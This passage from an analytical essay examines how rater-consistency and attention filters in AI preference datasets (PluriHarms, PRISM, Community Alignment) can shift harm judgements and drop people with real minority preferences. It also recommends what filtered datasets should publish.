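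The filter changes the average opinion in the sample. The more consistent half of participants, those with below-median ratios, rated the requests 13 points more harmful than the other half did. The correlation between a person's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the shift caused by filtering.

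Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, but their detailed results suggest the figure is 11%. They simulated panels of five people and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing the panels only from consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms. Drawing them only from inconsistent raters changed it on 11. The reported figure apparently adds the results of these two opposite filters, which total 28 requests, or 18.7%.

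Some of the 17 verdicts might also have changed if the researchers had removed a random half of the raters. If 52 of 100 people consider a request harmful, a random 50 of those 100 will have the opposite majority about 27% of the time, and PluriHarms contains many borderline requests. A comparison with random halves would show how much of the 11% comes from inconsistency, but the paper does not include one.

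In a model of 97 PluriHarms raters, none of the traits tested, including race, gender, age, education, income and politics, was a statistically significant predictor of inconsistency. The sample is too small to rule out modest effects. Still, a filter based on this ratio would probably leave the sample's demographic make-up almost unchanged while making its judgements of harm stricter, and demographic weighting could not correct that shift.

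Nobody knows yet whether this filter would improve a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train one, and they describe the effect of filtering or weighting by consistency as an open question.

### Whether inattention explains the contradictions

Inattention is the simplest explanation for why some raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and type of content. But they do not analyze raters separately by attention-check results, so their claim about raters who pass is unsupported.

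Their results for individual pairs do support the claim about content. Two random clicks on a 100-point scale land more than 30 points apart 49% of the time. Only 5% of raters gave ratings that far apart to two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, so at most about 10% of them can have been clicking at random. If the same people clicked at random throughout, they would account for about five percentage points of the inconsistency on any other pair. But 22% of raters were inconsistent on a pair about finding security flaws in software, and 24% on the pair about the nuclear reactor.

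Constant random clicking cannot explain most of those cases. Many people do not know what boron does in a reactor, for example, and may have guessed how dangerous each request was. Others may have skimmed the longer, more technical requests, which is still a form of inattention. Raters as a group also scored one reactor request 15 points higher than the other, so some may have seen a real difference between requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

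Inattention could also explain why inconsistent raters judge more leniently. Random clicks average 50, so inattentive raters look lenient on a clearly harmful request that careful raters score at 90.

Raters can also seem inconsistent because none of the options suits them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when language models wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer that reflected traditional values. In the other sets, a person who wanted such an answer had to choose among four that didn't fit, and might well choose differently the next time. Asking a model to write answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%. When a dataset has more varied answers, people with minority views have a better chance to show that their preferences are stable.

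Repeated items remain useful because they do not penalise unusual opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also say that judging an individual takes at least 15 to 20 repeats, so each person would have to rate roughly 190 to 400 items. The typical Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, and the typical PRISM participant made 19. With so few ratings per person, repeats can show how noisy a dataset is but are a poor basis for excluding anyone.

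Even with enough repeats, the cutoff should be lenient. In the study of chatbot memory described earlier, people who had passed the checks repeated their choice only 68% of the time. Over 20 repeats, they would average 13.6 matching choices, compared with 10 for someone choosing at random, and many individual scores in the two groups would overlap.

### What a dataset should publish

To judge a filter, other researchers need to know whether the people it removed would have given different ratings. Ali and colleagues report a total exclusion rate of about 25%, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues report more than 350 removals. In describing their checks, neither group compares the people removed with those who stayed or says how many people each rule removed. If a filter removes a quarter of the original sample and 60% of the remaining raters prefer an answer, the share of the original sample that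 prefers it could be anywhere from 45% to 70%.

In PRISM, 1,500 participants filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them went on to hold conversations. Researchers can check whether the other 104 had different backgrounds and stated values, but they cannot compare ratings because those 104 people never gave any. The figures do not show how many of the 104 dropped out by choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues could compare the ratings of consistent and inconsistent people only because the PluriHarms data link every rating to a rater. Anyone who doubts their inconsistency ratio can try another measure on the same 15,000 ratings. A dataset that has been filtered before publication should make the same kind of test possible by including:

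- **Counts at each stage.** These should cover every point of loss, from screen-outs to deleted ratings. People who failed several checks need a separate count, because otherwise the totals for each rule will not add up.
- **The rules.** Besides the details that belong in a preregistered plan, readers need to know whether a threshold applied to individuals or to a whole group, and who graded any written explanations.
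- **Exclusion rates for each group.** An overall rate of 10% could mean 8% of one group and 30% of another. The number of people in each group should accompany the rate, and the demographic information should ideally come from before the study.
- **The excluded ratings.** These can go in a separate file, with a code for each rater and the reason for exclusion, so that nobody trains on them by accident.

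Exclusion rates by group cannot show by themselves whether a filter was fair, because a high rate may reflect false claims of membership. The filter probably removed real disagreement if the excluded members of a group gave sensible answers to clear-cut items and differed from the majority only on questions of value, but probably not if they also got clear-cut items wrong, such as by choosing recipes over science essays.

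Researchers who publish excluded ratings must leave out anyone who withdrew consent, and may have to combine small groups or remove written answers that could identify someone. Publishing the attention tests makes them less useful for future studies, because workers and AI agents can learn the answers. Researchers can release the tests after collection ends and write new ones for the next dataset.

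A company can test its filter and publish the results without releasing its preference data. It can train a reward model on the ratings it kept, then report how often the model predicts the choices of the people it excluded, separately for clear-cut questions and questions of value. In the example with cautious and blunt answers, the model would predict the choices of people who answered at random about 50% of the time on both kinds of question. For people who prefer bluntness, it would be right about 90% of the time on the clear-cut questions but only 10% on the questions of value. Accuracy that far below chance would be strong evidence that the filter had removed people with real preferences.
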